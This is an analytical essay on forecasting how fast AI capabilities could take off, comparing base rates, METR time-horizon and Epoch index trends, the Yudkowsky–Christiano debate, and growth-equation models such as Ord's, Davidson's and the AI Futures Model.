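*chance of a jump = w·E + (1 − w)·T*

Shah's 5 per cent and AI Impacts' 14 per cent provide a low and a high value for *T*. Evolution is only one case. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* trials, which gives ⅔ for one out of one. That is generous to the discontinuity camp, since people talk about human evolution because its outcome was so extreme.

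| | Weight on evolution | Chance of a jump if *T* is 5% | Chance of a jump if *T* is 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 37.5% | 28% | 34% |
| Brain-like algorithm | 75% | 51% | 54% |

Nearly tripling the base rate for technology raises the estimates by only 3 to 6 points, while changing the kind of AI raises them by 20 or more. More studies of ships and bridges would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement. The figures are also rough because the two classes define a jump differently. AI Impacts measures it in years of earlier progress, while in the argument from evolution it is a difference in power over the world.

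Yudkowsky would not accept the calculation. He groups natural selection, humans and AGI together, but thinks the cases are too few and too different to supply a base rate. Narayanan and Kapoor object to compromise for another reason. They regard their view and that of *AI 2027* as two coherent accounts of how technology affects society, so a mixture could be inconsistent, and they think that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong wholesale. The two sides did look for shared ground together, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does not rule out the arithmetic above, which averages two probabilities and leaves each account intact. But it limits what the result means, because a 28 per cent chance of a jump is not a forecast of a moderately sudden takeoff.

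## What trend extrapolation can show

Trend extrapolation uses the most direct evidence about AI, its past progress, which base rates from ships, bridges and apes leave out. A forecaster chooses a measure of progress, fits a curve to its past values and assumes that whatever produced the curve will keep working the same way. The forecaster doesn't need to know what that process is, which is a large advantage because people in the field disagree about it.

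The assumption that a trend will continue is safest when the trend has many separate causes, since a success in one can make up for a setback in another. It is less safe when one cause dominates and could run out, as growth in spending on compute eventually must. Even when the trend continues as forecast, the extrapolation can mislead if the measure stops tracking what the forecaster wanted to know.

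### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely quoted trend in AI is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. Researchers write self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. Skilled contractors attempt them against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. Then an AI agent attempts each task six times. For each AI, METR fits the equation

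*ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *α* reflects the AI's ability and *β* is the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). For GPT-4 it was about 4 minutes. Horizons at higher reliability are much shorter. If *β* were 0.6, for example, the AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long.

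A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them much sooner. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are contractors who start without knowing the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours.

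In March 2025 METR reported that the length of tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR did not use an S-shaped curve because it had seen no slowdown, and the early part of such a curve gives very little information about where it will level off.

Later estimates show faster growth. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and noted that there had been no very large jumps. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, which shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *METR Time Horizons*, written soon afterwards, put growth at about tenfold a year but forecast that it would slow once reinforcement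 learning took up a sizeable share of developers' compute.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| METR, since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR, since 2023, enlarged set | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

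### From an hour to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, so going from a one-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes log₂(167), or about 7.4, doublings. That takes 52 months at 7 months per doubling and 30 months at 4. Two defensible readings of the same data therefore give dates for reaching a one-month horizon that are nearly two years apart.

The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working month after about 22 months. The same curve reaches an infinite horizon after 40 months, so it should not be extrapolated that far.

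The starting point for extrapolation was uncertain in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20. Within weeks, METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of one working month from each starting point.

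| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | At 7 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 35 months | 20 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 27 months | 15 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 9 months | 5 months |

With a 4-month doubling time, the top of the interval puts the working month in July 2026 and the bottom in late 2027. At this point, uncertainty about how good AI already was mattered more than uncertainty about how fast it was improving.

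The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date when the horizon reaches a working month by about 5 months at the faster rate and 8 at the slower one. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and the reanalysis couldn't test for one likely source of such an error, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to better contractors.

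### When the tasks run out

The wide interval for Opus 4.6 comes from a shortage of long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. When an AI solves most of the longest tasks, its success rate would fall to half only on tasks longer than those, so METR has to extrapolate the success curve as well as the trend. The enlarged set had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but people had timed only 5 of them, and METR estimated the other times. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

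In June, METR (2026) ran the best model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. The results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and a little extra information from Anthropic supported this. But when a model nearly exhausts a test, an advance well above the trend would give similar results, so the time horizon would have been a poor way to detect a jump around then.

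Measuring how long people take to do longer tasks is a lot of work. If four people attempt each of 30 tasks that take a working month, about as many as attempt each of METR's existing tasks, the timing alone takes about 20,000 hours, or ten years of one person's work. AI might be able to do month-long tasks before they finish. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and recommends monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends.

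The relationship between task length and difficulty may also change for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why tasks beyond 30 hours should follow the existing pattern. If difficulty levels off again among longer tasks, the horizon could rise sharply with only a small gain in ability.

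METR published an updated time horizon plot in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the evaluations useful.

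The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google reported for tasks inside their own companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, ability at real work would only lag the extrapolations by a fixed period, about 20 months if horizons double every 4 months. But Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, which would mean that ability at real work was growing more slowly than the extrapolations. He discusses several objections, including that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead.

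### A composite index and its change of slope

One way around the shortage of tasks is to combine many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item-response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its standard form,

*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

where *p* is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Models that took overlapping sets of tests end up on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models exhaust the old ones. The cost is that a point on the index, unlike an hour, has no meaning outside it.

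Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of slope in four measures: this index, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML, an index of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. Three measures had sped up. The best description was usually two straight lines, one for older models and one for models that reason at length before answering. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for.

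This procedure is better than choosing a curve by eye because it penalises curves that fit past data but predict later data poorly. It still did not settle the choice, because several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, and they diverge widely over a few years. The three measures that agreed consisted mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

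The slope seems to have changed again since. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for the assessment but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The main finding, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the difference.

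dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, interpreted the same data differently, suggesting that Anthropic's index scores jumped when it introduced the larger Mythos models and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. In its assessment, METR rejected a jump without any change of slope, but not this combination. Suppose the index used to gain 15 points a year and has just gained 30. If the slope has doubled, the index should gain another 30 next year. If it instead jumped about 5.5 points and now rises 1.63 times as fast as before, it should gain about 24. These forecasts are close enough that one more year of noisy scores might not show whether there was a jump.

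Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how strongly better AI speeds up research, which a curve fitted to past scores cannot measure.

An even sharper bend appeared in a more basic measure, how well a model predicts text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, tested on text from its own codebase. The error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A forecaster extrapolating the trend at the start of 2026 would have been badly wrong despite having over three years of smooth data. The measure covers one narrow kind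 of text, so it does not show that AI in general moved that far ahead of trend.

### The chess exchange

Epoch AI can at least test its curves against later data. Yudkowsky objects that the most important curve may not be among the candidates. He and Christiano argued about this in September 2021 with board games as the example, because Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo as a break in trend and Christiano disputed the size of the break.

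Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he thought a graph of chess engines' strength looked like, and whether the arrival of neural networks caused a visible jump. Yudkowsky guessed that the slope rose a little for Deep Blue, levelled off and then jumped for DeepMind's programs, but said he had no strong opinion. Christiano posted a list of yearly ratings, and admitted that it ended too early to show the full effect of neural networks. AI Impacts' series, which runs to 2018, is mostly smooth.

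Go was a harder case for Christiano. Before AlphaGo, Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year. Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo's successors were about six years ahead of that trend, after allowing for their greater compute. Yudkowsky worried that someone had picked this measure in hindsight because it made the result seem predictable, and said that the obvious choice was Elo, a rating based on the chance of winning.

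Christiano replied that the graph predated AlphaGo, so nobody had chosen it with hindsight. He then redid the calculation in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and the best new one was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in 5, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted some for hardware and inflated ratings and settled on about ten years, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5".

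Yudkowsky was right that the choice of unit mattered, since changing it nearly doubled the estimate. Christiano was right that a forecaster could have plotted the Go trend beforehand. He attributed the break in that trend to how few people had been working on Go.

### The curve that stays smooth until the end

Yudkowsky accepts that some trends are reliable. He called world output one of the smoothest measures that nobody could accuse him of handpicking, and said it is smooth because it adds up many small things. He expects it to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, so he thinks it would give no warning. Production passes through many stages, and speeding up one leaves the others as slow as before. If a new vaccine takes 300 days to reach the public and design takes one of them, an AI that designs it in an hour saves less than a day. In his view, output will respond only when AI can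 bypass the other stages, and by then it will be too late.

He and Nate Soares expect that people will find a smooth curve through AGI's arrival only after it has happened. According to a comment on *Continuity Assumptions*, they also doubt that the smooth curves will be the ones that matter most in practice. Kulveit replied that he could equally say some curves will jump, but mostly ones nobody cares about. Either side can therefore dismiss a curve that goes against it as unimportant, unless it has said beforehand which curves are important.

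Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for a prediction that people could check before the end, if AI is going to be unlike other technologies. Christiano was willing to name technologies that he expected AI to resemble, including semiconductors, cars and solar panels, and to extrapolate from them. The two also looked for something to bet on. Yudkowsky offered less that could be checked, such as a rough feeling that AI had progressed faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020.

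Christiano's reply is a good argument about method. Anyone could see within two months that Cotra's forecast was wrong, and she could correct it. Someone who declines to choose a curve never has to make that correction. The main development of the following years was that AI handled steadily longer programming tasks, and the exponential predicted this better than the sceptics of language models did.

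Trend extrapolation answers much less of the objection itself. A curve can be testable and still be the wrong one to extrapolate, and all the successful predictions concern AI that Yudkowsky would place below the threshold. A forecaster who knows that horizons doubled every few months up to 16 hours still can't tell from that whether an AI with a one-year horizon could redesign itself.

In the same conversation, Christiano did name a curve that both men would think important. He proposed measuring how well AI can make further AI progress without human help, and expected that ability to improve continuously. Yudkowsky doubted that such measures could capture a change in kind, and asked whether any had done so for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Five years later, METR was trying to measure something close to what Christiano had proposed, so it was possible to choose the right curve in advance,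 at least in this case. Forecasting the curve's shape was harder, because the main estimate now available is that the speed of progress doubled within about a year, and Anthropic has kept most of the evidence for this estimate private.

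## What models of mechanism add, and how much weight each approach deserves

A curve fitted to past scores can't show whether AI that speeds up research will go on to speed it up further. To answer that, a forecaster needs a mechanistic model, which means starting from the causes of progress, such as researchers, compute and the feedback between them, and working out the path that capability would take.

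### Yudkowsky's return curves

Five years after his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, suggested a way to make such arguments easier to check. Each side would write down a return-on-investment curve, showing how much additional ability a mind gains from the effort it puts into improving itself. It would then say which curves it thought evidence from sources such as human evolution, computer chips or chess programs had already ruled out. Yudkowsky left many questions about these returns open, so his report had no headline forecast.

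*Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a hostile blog post, quotes a story from Yudkowsky's report about why extending a trend did not satisfy him. Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about his graph of Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power. The graph showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same historical line. Human engineers had produced that line, and Yudkowsky wanted to know why it should keep its slope once there were machines far more powerful than the engineers.

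### The growth equation

Most recent models of AI improving AI use a simple return curve, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as his starting point. Let *A* be the capability of AI, and suppose that the amount it gains per year depends on its present level:

*dA/dt = k · A^r*

Here *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* sets how much existing capability helps produce more. The left side is the amount gained per year. The percentage gained per year is *k · A^(r − 1)*, so *r* determines how percentage growth changes as *A* rises. If *r* is below 1, percentage growth slows. If it is 1, percentage growth stays constant and *A* grows exponentially, like the reinvested bond in Yudkowsky's 2008 argument. If it is above 1, percentage growth keeps rising, and the curve becomes vertical at a definite date.

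When *A* and *k* both start at 1, the solution is *A = e^t* for *r* = 1, and otherwise

*A = [1 + (1 − r) · t]^(1/(1 − r))*

| *r* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Each doubling of *A* compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 19 | 15% longer |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | The same |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 12.9 | 3,125 | 13% shorter |

With *r* at 1.2, capability reaches infinity after five years. After one year the three curves are still close together, and real data would separate them even less, because nobody knows *k* in advance. If *A* reaches 2.7 after a year, a forecaster can choose a *k* for each value of *r* that fits this exactly. The three fitted curves then differ by about 5 per cent at six months, far less than the error in most measurements of AI, but after four years they reach about 24, 55 and 640.

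The value of *r* comes from an older model of economic growth, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

*dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)*

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, describes crowding. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress only about 1.5 times, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* describes how much harder new ideas are to find as the easy ones run out. If *β* is 0.4, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth from a fixed group of researchers by about a quarter.

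With a fixed number of human researchers, *r* is 1 − *β*, which is always below 1. Progress can stay exponential only if the number of researchers keeps growing. The result changes if AI does the research, because the supply of researchers then depends on *A*. Suppose that *A* measures how efficiently AI uses compute, and that *C* is the compute available. The AI workforce is *L = C · A*, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

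*r = 1 + λ − β*

So *r* exceeds 1 when *λ* is larger than *β*, meaning that the extra AI researchers help more than crowding hurts. The first and last rows of the table both set *λ* to 0.6 and differ only in whether *β* is 0.8 or 0.4.

Ord points out that this models an explosion in labour, since it covers AI doing the same work with less compute but not AI becoming cleverer. He regards it as something like a lower bound. The value of *r* also depends on the scale used to measure *A*. If *A* grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same progress has an *r* of 1 on one scale and 0 on the other. The choice between these scales doesn't affect whether the curve ever becomes vertical.

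### Davidson's compute-centred model

In 2023 Davidson put this kind of equation inside a larger simulation. Cotra had estimated in 2020 how much compute it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when developers could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. Davidson kept the idea of a compute requirement and added a second, lower one for AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks.

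Between the two thresholds, AI gradually takes over the work of AI research. The simulation divides the development of software and chips into many tasks. As effective compute rises, AI can do more of them, which adds to the labour available for research. The simulation uses a version of Jones's equation to calculate how much that labour, together with compute for experiments, improves software. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do still more of the tasks.

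If the second threshold needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the first, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, getting from the first to the second would take four years. If automation raises average growth to twentyfold a year, it would take about three years, which is Davidson's estimate.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that adding self-improvement moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts Davidson's original forecast at 2040. Compute and algorithms improved faster than he had expected, and with the newer data his simulation gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Updating the inputs therefore moved the date about as much as adding self-improvement had.

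### titotal's criticism of the AI 2027 model

AI Futures Project published its own model alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025 to forecast when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version extended METR's time horizons until they reached a length the forecasters judged sufficient. The forecasters gave 45 per cent weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon is 10 per cent easier than the last.

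In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* summarises its main objections and answers them. One concerned the shape of the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes *t₁* months and each later one takes a fraction *d* of the time before, infinitely many doublings take

*t₁ / (1 − d)*

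months. With the model's median first doubling of 4.5 months and *d* at 0.9, that is 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so an AI that can manage 15 minutes of work and one that can manage a millisecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same date.

The forecasters replied that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. They think the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so an AI with a millisecond horizon should start with a much longer doubling time. This is a fair answer to the millisecond case, but it makes the forecast depend on how the ease of doubling changes with capability, which nobody has measured. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, tried to estimate it by comparing the difficulty of coding projects of different lengths. He got a *d* of about 0.93 when comparing hours with weeks, and about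 0.7 when comparing weeks with years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months with a *d* of 0.93 and after 15 months with a *d* of 0.7.

The forecasters also have a theoretical reason to expect acceleration. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of compute, the curve must become vertical at some point. Ord's analysis suggests that an AI with an infinite horizon might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, because the infinite horizon would mean only that it does the kinds of task in the benchmark reliably at any length.

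Another of titotal's objections was that the model did badly at reproducing the past when run backwards. The forecasters traced this largely to a bug in the code that estimated how much AI was speeding up research. Fixing the bug moved the median date by nine months. That fix, along with corrections from another reader, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own, moved the median on Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

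The larger disagreement was about whether to use such models at all. titotal thinks people should not base major decisions on a model that lacks either a strong theoretical justification or a record of matching data. The forecasters answered that the alternative is "vibes", and that people already make decisions that depend on when AGI will arrive. Someone who starts a three-year law degree, for example, is betting that AGI will not make it worthless.

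The law school example shows that people can't avoid making some forecast, but it doesn't show that a detailed model forecasts better than a straight line. titotal had also shown that many curves fit the past data and lead to very different futures, and the forecasters agreed. This weakens a complicated model more than a simple one, because each additional parameter that the data can't determine has to be guessed.

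### The AI Futures Model

The replacement, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, combines a trend with a mechanism. Its inputs are the leading company's compute and staff, METR's time horizons, and estimates of how good AI is at research. The forecasters run it many times with different parameter values to get a spread of dates for several milestones.

In the first stage, the model extends the time horizon trend until AI can replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder. This extension allows for slower growth in compute and for AI's own contribution to research. The second stage concerns "research taste", or skill in choosing experiments and learning from them, and ends when AI matches the best human researcher, which the forecasters call the Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers.

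The speed of the third stage depends on whether better taste raises the value of each experiment faster than ideas become harder to find, a balance like the one between *λ* and *β*. With median parameters and only taste improving, each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last, though in 38 per cent of simulations the doublings get faster. In the earlier *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 30 per cent less time than the last. If the growth equation applied directly to research speed, the 20 per cent lengthening would correspond to an *r* of about 0.74 and the 30 per cent shortening to about 1.5.

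With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26 per cent chance that AI would go from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 per cent chance that it would do so in under three. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In some other simulations, takeoff stalled until more compute became available.

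The model's dates have moved a great deal, as Lifland's medians show.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, original *AI 2027* model | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| The same model after corrections | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| December 2025, AI Futures Model | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

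The move to 2031 came mostly from changes to the model. The forecasters attribute about two of the years to a lower estimate of AI's effect on research before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns. Another year came from counting the compute that experiments need. They say these improvements changed their views more than all the new evidence they had seen.

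In 2026, evidence led Daniel Kokotajlo to move his median forecast for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and then to November 2027 in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That is more than two years before Lifland's median, although both men use the same model with different parameters.

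Then METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4 per cent. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

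If those forecasts prove right, the original model will have been more accurate than its corrected successors, despite its bug. The corrections looked justified for most of this period, because Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. A better-supported version of a model can still be less accurate, though a single case can't show how often that happens.

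### Feedback that takes time

The growth equation and most models derived from it treat AI improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, an AI has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time, and argues that it largely determines how explosive growth can be.

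The early computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI running on them takes over the work of producing the next doubling. After the first two-year doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then half a year, then a quarter. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, so infinitely many doublings happen within four years.

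Now suppose that each generation takes a fixed six months, however good the AI is. Only eight generations fit into four years, and eight finite improvements produce a finite result, however large each one is, so the curve never becomes vertical. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires two things. The generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the total improvement must have no upper limit. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, the times do not shrink fast enough, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. The gain per generation, however, doesn't need to increase.

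Growth can still outpace every exponential without having a vertical asymptote. Ord's example for continuous growth is *dA/dt = A · log A*, which might describe *A* researchers who each become slightly more productive as their numbers grow. If *A* starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one year, 170 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it never reaches infinity. Very few equations for continuous growth behave this way, but if there is a minimum generation time, growth does so whenever the percentage gain per generation keeps rising without limit.

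A minimum time for each round of AI self-improvement seems very likely. Ord lists loops that take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that guides its own work, and others that take decades, such as inventing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly expects AI to speed up chip production last and software first, because training a new model is the shortest of its three loops. Fast loops probably run out of improvements if the rest of the system stays the same.

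Suppose that the first generation takes six months, that each one doubles capability and takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and that no generation can take less than a month. The first 17 generations take 50 months and multiply capability by about 130,000. After that, growth is exponential, with capability doubling every month until it reaches some other limit.

This weakens Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that a chain of self-improvement should either die out or explode, and that anything in between would need a coincidence. In the growth equation, growth is exponential only if *r* is exactly 1. With a minimum generation time, growth settles into an exponential as long as each generation improves on the last by about the same factor. That condition is also an assumption, since the factor could shrink as ideas run out, but an outcome between dying out and exploding no longer seems to require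 one exact value of *r*.

Takeoff could still be fast. A monthly doubling is a 4,096-fold gain in a year, and Ord says that AI which made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, would pack a decade of progress into each year. His doubts about an intelligence explosion are more about bottlenecks. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an account of an interview, contrasts Yudkowsky's old picture of one program rewriting its own code with today's loop, in which thousands of people and AI systems work together and AI takes over coding first. Coding may not be the slowest step, since researchers also have to decide which experiments to run.

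AI Futures Project reached a similar conclusion about generation time in the same month as Ord. Its August 2026 update added a simulation of the training run that a company needs before it can use its software improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its results.

### When a trend should beat a model

The growth equation gives a rough idea of how far ahead a trend is the better guide. Extending the trend introduces little error in the short run but may fail completely in the long run. Suppose the true *r* is either 0.8 or 1.2, and a forecaster ignores it and extends an exponential at the starting growth rate. After one year the forecast is wrong by about 10 per cent. After four years it is 3 times too high if *r* is 0.8 and 57 times too low if *r* is 1.2.

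A model does better only if the forecaster knows *r* fairly precisely. Someone who correctly estimates it at 1.2, with a possible error of 0.1 either way, should expect a capability after four years of anywhere from 165 to infinity, because at 1.3 the curve becomes vertical after three years and four months. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth will explode unless the forecaster assumes a particular equation, because weak returns can later become strong and strong returns can become weak.

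A fitted trend therefore deserves more weight than a model when the record is long, the forecast is short and no major cause is about to change. AI Futures Project applies a version of Lindy's law to trends, so METR's time horizons, which go back to 2019, might support a forecast of several years but not of thirty. A trend also does better when it measures the right thing. In August, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated how much AI speeds up programmers from three numbers, which each of the three forecasters chose for himself. Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2 times, the speed-up at full automation at 20 times, and the doubling time of the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) at 5 months. The extra speed must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gave May 2028, not far from the dates the full model gave with his parameters.

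A model deserves more weight when the forecaster has good reason to think an input will change. Companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on compute forever, and extrapolating a trend does not account for when they will stop. A forecaster can also use a model to estimate the effects of something that has never happened, such as a year's pause in building larger data centres, by changing one input and leaving the rest alone.

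Modeling the mechanism also shows which uncertain quantities matter. Before December 2025, few people would have guessed that the choice between exponential and accelerating growth in time horizons would move Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder by five years.

### When the mechanism changes

Yudkowsky's question to Kurzweil is the hard case for extrapolating from past progress. Until recently, nearly all AI progress came from human researchers, so the historical trend mostly reflects what a growing number of people with growing budgets can do. If AI takes over the research, the trend may continue, but its history would be weak evidence that it will.

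A model is supposed to handle cases where past trends stop working, but its most important numbers come from the same past. Economists estimate crowding and the difficulty of new ideas from human research. Crowding might be worse among copies of one AI than among people, because the copies tend to have the same ideas, or milder, because they can share everything they learn. With *β* at 0.6, a *λ* of 0.4 gives an *r* of 0.8 and a *λ* of 0.8 gives an *r* of 1.2, the two extremes in the first table. So the models are weakest where trends stop working. Kokotajlo called his group's model the best available but trusted it less on the speed of takeoff than on when takeoff would begin. He added that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about the parameters.

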